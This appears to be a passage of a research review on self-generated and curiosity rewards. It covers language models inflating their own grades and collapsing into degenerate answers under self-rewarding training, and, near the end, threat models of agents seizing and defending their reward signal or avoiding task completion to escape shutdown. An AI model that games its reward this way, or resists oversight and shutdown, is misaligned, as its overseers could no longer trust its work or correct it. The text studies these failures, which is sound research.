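Of the three, the comparison between a scrolling person and a curious agent has the best experimental support, because the participants left a known reward to look at more pictures. If they wanted novelty, as the models suggest, then the feed is more like a television with a million channels than one that shows static. The difference affects what might help. Making outcomes predictable would free an agent from noise. A chronological feed would be more predictable than an algorithmic one, but every post would still be new, so a person who scrolls for novelty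 would have nearly as much reason to continue.

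## Language models that are trained on their own judgements

A language model can be the source of its own reward, whereas slot machines and feeds are outside the people who use them, and the television is outside the agent in the maze. The model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. These probabilities are its policy. In the usual training for mathematics, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program rewards the ones that match the known solution.

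Supplying known solutions is expensive, and many tasks have none. Researchers have therefore tried rewards that come from the model itself: its grade for an answer, its confidence while writing the answer, or the agreement among several of its answers.

### One training step with each reward

To earn a self-grade, the model answers a question and then writes a number g between 0 and 1 for the quality of the answer. The reward is

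r = g

The training algorithm subtracts b, a running average of past rewards, from g, the grade the model gives its own answer. If g − b is positive, the algorithm makes everything the model just wrote more likely. For example, if b is 0.6 and the model gives itself 0.9, both the answer and the grade of 0.9 become more likely, regardless of how good the answer is.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward confidence instead. They use a measure called self-certainty:

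r = average of KL(U ‖ p) over the tokens of the answer

Here p is the model's set of probabilities for the next token, and U gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the divergence is 0 if each has a probability of 0.25, 0.43 if one has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The divergence does not depend on whether the favoured token is right. At each step the model writes seven answers to a question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the answers with a positive result more likely.

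With majority vote, the reward is

r = 1 if the final answer is the most common one in the group, otherwise 0

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets 12 four times, 15 twice, and 9 and 7 once each. Each answer of 12 earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0. After the same subtraction and division, these rewards become +1 and −1, so the model becomes more likely to answer 12. If all eight answers had been 12, each would have earned the maximum reward of 1, but subtracting the average would have left 0, so the rewards would not have changed the model.

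### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested self-grading on two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, "accuracy" was a ROUGE score, which measures how much of a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples, under one of three conditions:

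- **Control:** the model only answered, and its reward was its true accuracy.
- **Honest:** the model answered and graded itself, but its reward was still its true accuracy.
- **Selfgrade:** the model answered and graded itself, and the grade was its reward.

The prompts were the same in Honest and Selfgrade, so a difference between those two should come from what the grade controlled.

Under Selfgrade, where Llama graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. Under Control, where it didn't grade itself, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20.

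Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest. Control over the reward therefore explains about 0.37 of the inflation under Selfgrade, and the models graded too generously even when high grades did not increase their reward. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because ROUGE gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference, and a model could reasonably grade such a summary well above its score. On arithmetic and sentiment, where the right answer is clear, inflation under Honest was close to zero or negative.

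Under Selfgrade, grade inflation on the sentiment task was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because honest work can be expected to earn less reward there, which makes a guaranteed high grade more attractive. A simpler explanation, that grades are capped at 1, could account for much of the difference. A model that classifies 80% of the reviews correctly can't inflate its grades by more than 0.2.

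Inflating grades didn't always mean giving up on the task. Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right under Selfgrade.

They also prove that inflation is the best policy for an agent with this reward. Suppose that one action always earns 1 and honest work earns at most q < 1. An agent that always takes the first action collects 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that does honest work once and then behaves optimally collects at most q + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − q, whatever the value of γ. This result is close to obvious once the model can write the 1 itself. The experiment also showed that ordinary training brought models close to this policy within 500 rounds, though nobody had told them to cheat.

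Africa and Ting call this behaviour wireheading. Even in its narrow sense, the word fits this case better than anything the curious agents did, because the number the model writes is its reward. But the model didn't bypass a safeguard, since the researchers had made writing the number part of its job. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not exploit this setup, or might exploit it more subtly.

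### Early gains without known answers

A model can't directly write its own confidence score or majority vote, and rewards based on them work surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on 7,500 maths problems. The table shows its accuracy on school maths (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH500) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
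|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Known solutions | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding agreement with the majority vote worked about as well as rewarding agreement with the known solutions. Rewarding self-certainty led to slightly worse results in maths but better results in programming, which this training did not include. Zhao and colleagues think this is because self-certainty rewards the whole text of an answer, including the reasoning, and not only the result.

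It is less clear how much mathematics the models learned. Training with self-certainty as the reward raised a smaller model's GSM8K score from 0.2% to 71.1% in the same study. Before training, that model had responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, so much of the rise must come from learning to give a usable answer at all.

### How the training collapses

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. When rewarded for agreeing with the majority vote of its own answers, the model at first matched or beat a copy trained on the known solutions. Later, its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five self-generated rewards, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. The most stable settings only delayed the collapse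 to around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems.

Their analysis of majority vote explains much of this. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let τ be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous policy. If the algorithm trained to completion on one vote, the new probability would be

p′ = p e^(1/τ) / (p e^(1/τ) + 1 − p)

With τ = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% rises to 64% after one vote, then to 83%, 93%, 97% and 99%. Each step of real training moves only part of this distance, but in the same direction as long as the majority answer stays the same. The formula has no term for whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, in which the model ends up certain of whichever answer it considered most likely.

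He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred, whether that answer was right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong.

What a collapsed model writes depends on how the reward combines the model's confidence in each token. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores about 0.35 and a hundred-token answer about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards average the confidence per token, and these led to repetition. For example, if a model adds 200 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each to a 50-token answer with an average entropy of 0.5, the average falls to about 0.11,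 and the answer looks far more confident without being any better.

A model rewarded for matching the majority vote of its own samples can also learn to give every question the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions that, by step 846, gave 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. Asked for the amount of sucrose in a solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then answered 0. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. All of its samples agreed, so each received the full reward of 1. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a model that did the same, also after correct reasoning.

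The samples are generated independently, so they agree only if the model is likely to give the same answer each time. It can achieve this by solving the problem correctly or by always answering 0. Always answering 0 also works on problems that the model can't solve, which is probably why the model learns to do it.

Self-certainty seems to fail more slowly. Zhao and colleagues reported no exploitation when the current version of the model did the scoring, and He and colleagues found that self-certainty and majority vote lasted longest of the five rewards. But *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that continued training on average self-certainty can raise confidence while accuracy falls. The simplest explanation is that the favourable results come from shorter training, though the models and data also differed.

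A wrong vote doesn't always do harm. He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, and it went from wrong to right on two other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) proposes why majority vote can stand in for verification. It examines whether the errors in the reward have a shared component across a batch of questions. If wrong votes on different questions push the model in unrelated directions, they should largely cancel, while the useful pushes add up. On this account, the answer 0 is so damaging because every wrong vote then pushes the model in the same direction.

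### Bonuses for surprise

Training on known solutions has a problem of its own, which is that a model's answers become more and more alike and it stops finding new approaches. Some researchers have responded by adding a curiosity bonus. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, use the average surprisal of the model's own answer:

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(token)

where T is the number of tokens and π(token) is the probability the model gave to each one. They warn that a model could exploit this bonus by writing improbable but poor answers. They therefore cap it at a fraction of the ordinary reward and reduce its weight ω during training:

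total = r + ω min(|r|/κ, αB)

where α scales the bonus and κ sets the cap. If r = −1 for a wrong answer, κ = 2 and ω = 1, no amount of strangeness can lift the total above −0.5. The bonus raised the model's average on four maths tests from 48.2% to 50.6%. When the researchers left ω at its starting value throughout, the average stayed at 48.2%, so all of the gain depended on phasing the bonus out.

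The cap stops a strange wrong answer from scoring higher than a correct one, but not from scoring higher than an ordinary wrong one. If every answer to a hard question is wrong, subtracting the group's average leaves only the differences in bonus. Unless all the bonuses have reached the cap, training then makes the strangest wrong answers more likely. This follows from the formula, and Dai and colleagues consider it a benefit because confident mistakes get the largest penalty.

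In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) applied random network distillation to the language model's internal features. When they gave the novelty bonus to all answers, training became unstable, because the model could raise its reward "simply by generating novel garbage". They then gave it only to correct answers, so that a wrong answer could never outscore a correct one.

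This removed the reward for garbage but not for useless variety. The model's wording became more varied, but it averaged 45.1% on five maths tests, compared with 45.6% for the same training without the bonus. Punjwani and Goldblum point out that a model can increase its variety by rephrasing one solution. A reworded correct answer can earn more than a plain correct one that uses the same method. After training, the model also did somewhat worse than before on tests of general knowledge and other abilities that the maths reward didn't measure.

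Their remedy was to use two models. An explorer gets the novelty bonus, a filter keeps the explorer's short, correct solutions, and a separate student learns from those without the bonus. The student averaged 51.8% after several rounds. The explorer does seem to find useful solutions, and the damage seems to come from continuing to train the same model with the bonus afterwards.

Other designers also restrain such bonuses. *Count Counts* (2025) warns that a bonus on too many tokens would invite "aimless exploration", and keeps only the strongest signals. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rewards a response for differing from the others to the same prompt in the model's internal representation, but gives this bonus a weight of only 0.1. The formula for this difference does not account for quality, so the method relies on the main reward to make the variety useful.

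### The same quantity with the opposite sign

The surprise bonus of Dai and colleagues is the average of −log π. One of the confidence rewards that ended in repetition is the average of log π, the same quantity with the sign reversed, so the two kinds of reward go wrong in opposite directions. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) notes that exploration methods mostly maximise entropy, while its own method minimises it.

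| | Curious agent near a television | Language model rewarded for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At first | Unfamiliar places pay, and most contain something to learn | Confident answers pay, and they are more often right |
| As it learns | The reward for anything learnable falls | The reward rises |
| What still pays | Noise | More certainty, right or wrong |
| Where it ends | Watching random pictures | Writing the same sure text again and again |

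A curious agent stops getting rewards for what it has already learned, which normally keeps it from getting stuck. A model rewarded for its own confidence lacks this protection, because each step towards certainty earns a higher reward than the last. In this respect, it is closer to an agent that stays in a dark room and predicts more darkness.

A language model rewarded for surprising text can exploit the bonus like an agent watching a noisy television, but it can produce the noise itself by writing improbable tokens at any time. If it kept writing one strange sentence, that sentence would become probable and stop earning the bonus. The model therefore has to write something different each time, and only random text stays unpredictable indefinitely.

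A curious agent gets trapped only if it finds or makes something that its forward model can't predict, so the risk depends on its surroundings. A language model that grades itself doesn't depend on its surroundings in this way, because it can give a 1 to any answer to any question, and better questions wouldn't prevent that. Once it has learned to do this, improving its answers earns it no more reward, whereas an agent captured by a television has at least learned how to reach it.

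A language model rewarded for its confidence, or for agreeing with the majority vote among its own answers, can't set its reward directly. But the reward depends only on the model's own probabilities, and training can change those without improving the answers.

### Outside checks, frozen graders and early stopping

The most direct remedy is to base the reward on a check outside the model, such as a program that runs the model's code or verifies its proofs. He et al. point out that a compiler doesn't become less reliable as the model improves. This remedy works only where such a check exists, and it protects only the abilities that the check tests. Punjwani and Goldblum note that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward for its maths.

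Self-grading may be safer when judging an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding the combination is hard, but checking it takes only arithmetic. The model judged its own solutions in response to a separate prompt. Around step 200 its verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the model's true success rate kept rising. This is more encouraging than the inflated grades for summaries, where no simple calculation could check the answer. However, they tested only one kind of puzzle, and the smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two checking prompts they tried.

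Another option is to score the answers with a frozen copy of the original model, so that training can't lower the grader's standards. But the copy's flaws are also fixed, and the policy can keep trying answers until it finds one that exploits them. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with self-certainty, the model began adding a second, already solved problem to the end of its answers at around step 100. The frozen copy was very confident about the extra text, so the score went up while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model prevented this in their runs, but it means that the grading standard changes as the model trains.

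*Co-rewarding* tries to get some of both by using a copy of the model that changes slowly. In another version, the majority answer to a rephrased question serves as the label for the original, and vice versa. Both versions trained more stably than plain majority vote, although a model that answered 0 to every question would still agree with itself on a rephrased one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the curiosity signal as a defence, subtracting reward from answers that a random-network predictor flags as unfamiliar, because a grader is thought to be least reliable on answers unlike those it was trained on. This might well catch an oddity such as an extra solved problem, but it might also penalise a good answer that happens to be original.

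The remaining option is to stop training after the early gains. With majority vote, He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. Even training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong did no lasting damage, and accuracy on other tests improved. However, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a model trained on problems from a 2025 maths competition, where its majority answers were almost always wrong, agreement approached 100% and accuracy fell to zero. The two results may be compatible, because He and colleagues measured accuracy on problems outside the training set. If the 2026 paper measured it on the competition problems themselves, accuracy had to fall as the model became certain of wrong answers to them.

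When to stop training depends heavily on the model. Under deliberately harsh settings, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. He and colleagues define collapse as the point where the accuracy of the reward, meaning how well it matches the true reward, drops below 1%. They say that finding this point requires no known solutions, but measuring the match does require them. The reward can't be used to detect collapse because it keeps rising. A designer without any solutions could still watch for sudden changes in response length, or for the same final answer to unrelated questions. A safer plan would be to solve a few dozen problems by hand, keep them out of training, and stop when the model starts getting them wrong.

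## What self-generated rewards imply for an agent's goals

If a designer stops training a language model before it collapses, the model no longer receives the reward but keeps the habits that the reward produced. An agent in front of a television would also keep its habits if its designer switched off the curiosity bonus. Whether the agent would then walk away depends on what it was pursuing, if anything.

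### Does a captured agent want noise?

On one view, the agent's goal is its reward, and the television is a way to get it. On another, reward shaped the agent's behaviour without becoming its goal. Such an agent might instead be pursuing this particular television, or flickering screens in general. Or perhaps so simple a learner has no goals, just as a thermostat has none.

The designer could help tell these views apart by removing the television, switching off the bonus after training, or telling the agent about a brighter television elsewhere. Brightness matters because squared error grows with contrast. If a second screen showed the same ten pictures with features twice as large, it would give a reward of 3.6 per step instead of 0.9. For an agent 20 steps away, going to that screen would be worth about 294 in discounted curiosity reward, compared with 90 for staying put.

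| Change | Reward is the goal | Reward only shaped the behaviour | The agent has no goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television removed | Goes to the next best source of surprise it knows | Returns to the old spot or looks for another screen, until training changes the habit | Does whatever its policy happens to produce for the new view |
| Bonus switched off, no further training | Leaves once it can tell, or restores the bonus if it can | Keeps watching | Keeps watching |
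| News of a brighter television | Goes there | Goes only if it learned to pursue screens in general | Nothing, since it has no way to take in the news |

These predictions come from how learning agents work, not from experiments on captured ones.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming that a trained agent pursues reward. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that reward during training strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone enjoys eating pizza, for example, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the shop is nearby". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if the person was having them.

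Turner's other example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, which was presumably about trash. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more often, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that.

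This fits the curious agents in mazes fairly well. Burda and colleagues trained theirs with PPO, a method Turner's essay explicitly covers. The policy receives pictures and produces actions. It doesn't receive the reward, which the algorithm uses only to adjust the network's weights. The agent also learns to predict its future reward, but PPO uses those predictions to train the policy, not to choose actions. So if the designer stopped training and switched off the bonus, the agent would keep watching, because nothing its policy depends on would have changed.

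Turner argues that training which selects agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, rewarding the agent for reaching it also favours agents that head for red things. For the captured agent, "watch this television", "watch anything that flickers", "be surprised" and "get reward" all led to the same behaviour, so its training didn't favour any one of them.

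Curiosity makes it unusually hard to tell whether an agent cares about what its reward tracks or about the reward itself. A robot can care about trash without caring about reward, and the difference is easy to see. But an agent that cared about being surprised would behave almost exactly like one that cared about its curiosity reward. Their behavior would differ only if the reward stopped tracking surprise. If the designer switched off the curiosity bonus, for example, the agent that cared about surprise would keep watching an unpredictable television, while the one that cared about reward would leave.

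### Switching off the bonus while the agent still learns

After a training cut-off, an agent only acts, whereas people learn and act at the same time. *Two notions of a goal* draws this distinction, and it matters for the test. Suppose the agent is still learning when the bonus disappears, and that it chooses by comparing learned values. With β = 0.01, it values watching at 0.90 and setting off for the goal at 0.605. For simplicity, let these be its only two options. Each unrewarded step of watching then changes its estimate from V to

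V − α(V − γV) = V(1 − α(1 − γ))

where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the estimate falls by only 0.1% per step, so the agent watches for about 400 more steps before it leaves. A planner that checked the current reward function would leave at once.

In a similar test, described by Barto, Mollenauer trained rats to run down an alley for food. Rats that had trained while hungry ran more slowly as soon as they were tested well fed, before they could learn that the food was now less rewarding. That looks more like wanting food than like a fixed habit. But hunger may also make rats run faster in general, so the immediate change doesn't prove that they were thinking about the food. An artificial agent could also pass the test through habit alone. If β were one of its inputs and varied during training, it could learn one habit for high β and another for low β.

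### Where reward could become the goal

Turner acknowledges several limits to his argument. He accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, and expects capable agents to have weaker, secondary values about it. He also makes an exception for AIXI, an idealised agent defined as a maximiser of reward. The idealised agents that Ring and Orseau placed next to a delusion box are exceptions too, because their definitions also make reward or some other fixed quantity the goal.

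Turner's reply to the convergence argument is less convincing for curious agents. Some algorithms are guaranteed to find the policy with the most reward, even if that policy is to seize the reward button. Turner points out that this guarantee requires the agent to try everything, and a real agent that tried everything would soon kill itself. But a curiosity bonus rewards an agent for trying unfamiliar things, so a curious agent is more likely than most to press the button by accident. Turner suggests keeping the button away from the agent until it understands what pressing it would do, but a designer can't do the same with every source of noise in a building.

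Language models are another difficult case. A model that has read about reinforcement learning already has the concept of reward when its training by reward begins, so the training can strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner did not analyse this case in his essay, and he has since accepted that it weakens one of his arguments.

According to *Reward Function Design*, many planning agents score plans with a learned value function rather than the reward function itself. Training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they can differ elsewhere. A planner told about a brighter television would have to estimate its value from screens it has already seen. It might overrate the new screen or ignore it, and neither response would show that reward was no longer its underlying goal.

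The view that reward only shaped behaviour seems the best supported for the captured agents in mazes and games. It is hard to distinguish from the view that these agents have no goals, since the two differ mainly in how far the learned behaviour adapts. If someone blocked the usual corridor and the agent took a detour to the television, "it wants to watch" would be a useful summary. If it walked into the barrier, describing its habits would be enough. Saying that the agent wants reward adds the prediction, which is probably false, that it would try to get the bonus back if it lost it.

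### Rewards as stand-ins for fitness

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) use an analogy to evolution to explain why someone might build a reward for novelty or surprise when they care about something else. Evolution favours animals that leave descendants, but animals find food, warmth and play rewarding. On this account, a good reward is one that leads a particular learner to do well by a separate standard, which they call fitness.

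They define the best reward function for an agent A as

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's whole history as it learns from reward r, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. The average E covers all the environments that the agent might face. The agent never sees F. Someone else, whether a designer or evolution, compares the fitness of agents with different rewards and keeps the reward that did best.

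In their first experiment, the agent lived in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness was the number of steps it spent not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best one based only on fitness penalized thirst, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

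Only a narrow range of penalties did better than none, and fitness peaked when the penalty for being thirsty while hungry was 0.04 per step. Some rewards kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but made drinking so attractive that it didn't eat enough. This is a case of capture without any noise, because the agent pursued drinking at the expense of the eating that drinking was supposed to support.

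A second experiment used boxes that held food only while closed, so the agent had to eat immediately after opening one. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of the agent's life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized opening a box less than doing nothing, so the agent "played" with the boxes for 10,000 steps and already knew how to use them when food arrived. Here too, other reward functions made agents open boxes even more often but eat less.

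The clearest case for curiosity comes from Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors, and could see a worm only when it stood in the same place. After the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at one of the other two ends. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

r = β₁ × (1 if just fed, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

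where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term rewards it for doing what it hasn't done recently.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

When the simulated bird was rewarded only for eating, which was exactly what the designer wanted, it ate about one worm per lifetime. Its model of the world had no memory, so it kept predicting worms where the bird had already eaten one, and the bird got stuck. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times the weight of food, which kept the bird moving between corridors despite its faulty model. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to make up for an agent's limitations.

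They note that this complicates the standard advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook that reward should tell an agent what to achieve and not how. They still consider it good advice for people who write rewards by hand, but their own rewards came from an extensive search. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a different search method and also found rewards that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did.

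### Why a chosen reward can fail elsewhere

The best reward does at least as well as the fitness-based one by definition, but only on average over the environments used in the search. Singh and colleagues didn't test their rewards outside those environments, but the formula for the bird suggests how a reward could do worse elsewhere. If the worm always reappeared in the same place, eating there at every step would earn the bird 0.147 each time. An action it had neglected for ten steps would earn about 0.89, so the bird would leave the food to look at an empty corridor.

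A prediction-error bonus chosen in mazes without televisions can fail in the same way in a maze that has one. If the search had included such mazes, it would probably have selected learning progress instead, provided learning progress was among the candidates.

Barto expects evolution to have built rewards around features that stayed constant over many generations. He thinks curiosity depends so heavily on an animal's own memory and expectations because these are part of every environment it lives in. An evolved reward is therefore least reliable where one of those constant features has recently changed. An endless supply of new pictures at one click each is a plausible example of such a change, and it may be why novelty-seeking kept some people in the random region of Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment.

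A reward can also become unsuitable because the agent improves. Singh and colleagues quote an argument by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels that someone who fully understood the world would leave more descendants by caring only about descendants. Stand-in goals, such as a taste for food, help people who understand the world less well. If the bird acquired a memory, it would need a much smaller novelty bonus, but it would still have the original one. Potential-based shaping rewards don't cause this problem because they leave the best policy unchanged. For the same reason, they couldn't have helped the bird, which needed a different policy from the one that was best under its faulty model.

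On this account, two gaps separate a designer's purpose from an agent's behaviour. The reward is a proxy for fitness, and whatever the agent learns to pursue is a proxy for the reward. Turner uses evolution as an example of the second gap, because selection for fitness produced people who mostly don't aim at fitness.

### Agents that set their own goals

Some agents also choose what to attempt. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) surveys agents that generate goals and learn to reach them. ("Autotelic" comes from the Greek for "self" and "end".) Each goal consists of a description, which the policy receives as an input, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. An agent might pick "stand next to the blue door", try to get there, and reward itself according to its own measure of success.

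It is much more natural to say that such an agent has goals, because if it switches its goal from the blue door to the red one, its behaviour changes immediately, without new training. A designer could even direct it to a brighter television by giving it the goal "watch the screen in room six". But the agent still needs a standard for deciding which goals are worth choosing.

Part of it can come from experience, if the agent draws its goals from situations it has already seen. This doesn't help a captured agent, which has mostly seen television pictures. People can also suggest goals in words. In most designs, though, the final choice depends on a rule written by the designer, such as favouring goals that are new, that are neither too easy nor too hard, or that the agent is getting better at reaching.

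These rules have the same strengths and weaknesses as the curiosity rewards they resemble. Suppose the agent sets itself the goal of making the ten-picture television show a particular picture within seven presses. It will succeed about 52% of the time, however much it practises. This goal would always count as ideal under a rule that favours medium difficulty, but under a rule that favours improvement, the agent would drop it after enough attempts to see that its success rate wasn't rising.

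An agent that writes its own test of success can also make the test too easy, much as self-grading language models learned to give themselves high marks. So even when an agent chooses its own goals, a designer still has to set a standard for which goals are worth having, rather than for what the agent should do.

### Rewards from the world instead

If agents can so easily satisfy their own standards without doing anything useful, it might be better to take their rewards from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect a new generation of agents to reach superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience, whereas today's language models learn mostly from human data. The newsletter Turing Post summarises their position on reward as "grounded in consequences, not click‑worker opinions".

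For example, an assistant asked to improve someone's fitness could earn reward from measurements of their heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback could then adjust which measurements count. Silver and Sutton see this kind of adjustment as a way to correct a reward before it does much harm.

A reward like this would give the agent no reason to watch random pictures, since watching them doesn't improve anyone's heart rate. But better health takes months, so an agent that learned only from the result would wait a long time for its first reward, the same problem that led designers to use curiosity. Designers would be tempted to add an exploration bonus, which could get the agent stuck watching random pictures.

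The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a more basic objection in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He accepts that powerful AI may well consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he denies that making them follow human commands or care about human welfare is a straightforward problem that the agents' proponents already know how to solve in outline.

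A reward can be grounded in real consequences and still be a poor measure of what anyone wants. The points in *CoastRunners* did come from hitting targets in the game. A step counter's total rises when its owner walks, but also when somebody ties it to a dog. User feedback could catch this kind of error, but an agent rewarded through feedback may learn to value whatever makes the user approve, and deceiving the user would sometimes be the easiest way to get approval.

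In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects such failures to come "roaring back" in future systems because their reward functions are written in code rather than natural language. Prediction-error curiosity illustrates the concern, since its formula doesn't refer to learning or to the goal. A person told to "explore the maze" would know that watching static doesn't count.

Byrnes seems right that grounding leaves the main problem unsolved. Still, a reward that people can adjust is better than a fixed formula, at least while the agent can't influence or prevent the adjustment. The disagreement also matters in practice. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce their firm's investment in a laboratory where Silver is building a "superlearner", meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training. Because they are investors, their page shows what the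 laboratory hopes to do but isn't evidence that it will succeed. Such a system would start without having read about reward, so Turner's original argument fits it better than it fits a language model.

### Is capture harmless?

Capture is a fairly safe way to fail for the agents in the experiments, because an agent watching static in a simulated maze does no damage. This holds only if nobody depends on the agent's work, producing the noise does no harm, and the agent can't do anything to get more noise or keep what it has. A captured rescue robot would not meet the first condition, and a robot that broke windows to make its own noise would not meet the second.

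The third assumption depends on how well the agent plans. If there were a 1% chance at every step that someone would unplug the television for good, the discounted value of watching would fall from 90 to about 45. An agent that planned for reward and understood the risk would give up as many as 34 steps of watching to lock the door, even allowing for the chance that the television is unplugged in the meantime. The agents in mazes didn't protect the television because they had no lock, had no concept of an unplugged television and didn't plan.

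Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would consider at least two explanations of its reward. The reward might depend on the state of the world that the designer cares about, or only on the signal that reaches the agent. Past experience fits both explanations, so the agent would run an easy test, such as covering a sensor. Once it learned that the reward depended only on the signal, it would take control of the signal and protect it from anyone who might interfere, including people. Some risk would always remain, so the agent could always use more resources to reduce it.

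The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must plan for future reward, and Turner doubts that training produces agents that do. It must also form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would, have no strong bias towards the explanation its designer prefers, and judge the test worth running. Finally, it must have a wide enough range of actions to take control and be capable enough to overcome the people who object.

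The agent also has to care about the distant future to guard against slow threats. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted by about 0.00004, so the agent has almost no reason to guard against them. A designer who used a discount factor much closer to 1, perhaps to help the agent reach distant goals, would weaken the protection that discounting provides.

*Goal Hijacking* describes a related problem that can arise without tampering. An agent might keep acquiring resources, information and control, because these often predict future intrinsic reward well, and never use them for its task. The paper's simplest example is an agent that receives a small bonus for staying active. If finishing the task means shutting down, the agent may earn more reward by never finishing.

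An agent might try to control its reward even if reward isn't its goal. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that a robot trained to collect trash might still want control of the reward button, so that nobody could use it to change what the robot cares about. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking. By the same reasoning, an agent that had come to value a particular television might guard it without caring about reward. Such behavior would require an agent that plans and can foresee changes to itself, and the captured agents in mazes show no sign of doing either.

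### The danger of exploring well

Capture should also be compared with successful exploration, which can itself destroy an agent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2021) considers agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run in any computable environment. Such an agent can't leave any option untested forever, because in some environment the untested option is the best one. If some options are fatal, it eventually tries one of those too. The paper proves that the agent will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1, unless it reaches a situation so good that nothing untried could improve on it.

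If a lever in the maze destroys the agent, and the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying it at each step, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 steps. Turner starts from a similar observation but concludes that real agents won't explore so thoroughly, because doing so would be stupid. The two positions are compatible, since practical agents don't come with the guarantee and the theorem therefore doesn't imply that they will destroy themselves. But designers add curiosity to make agents explore more thoroughly, and it rewards unfamiliar outcomes whether or not they are reversible.

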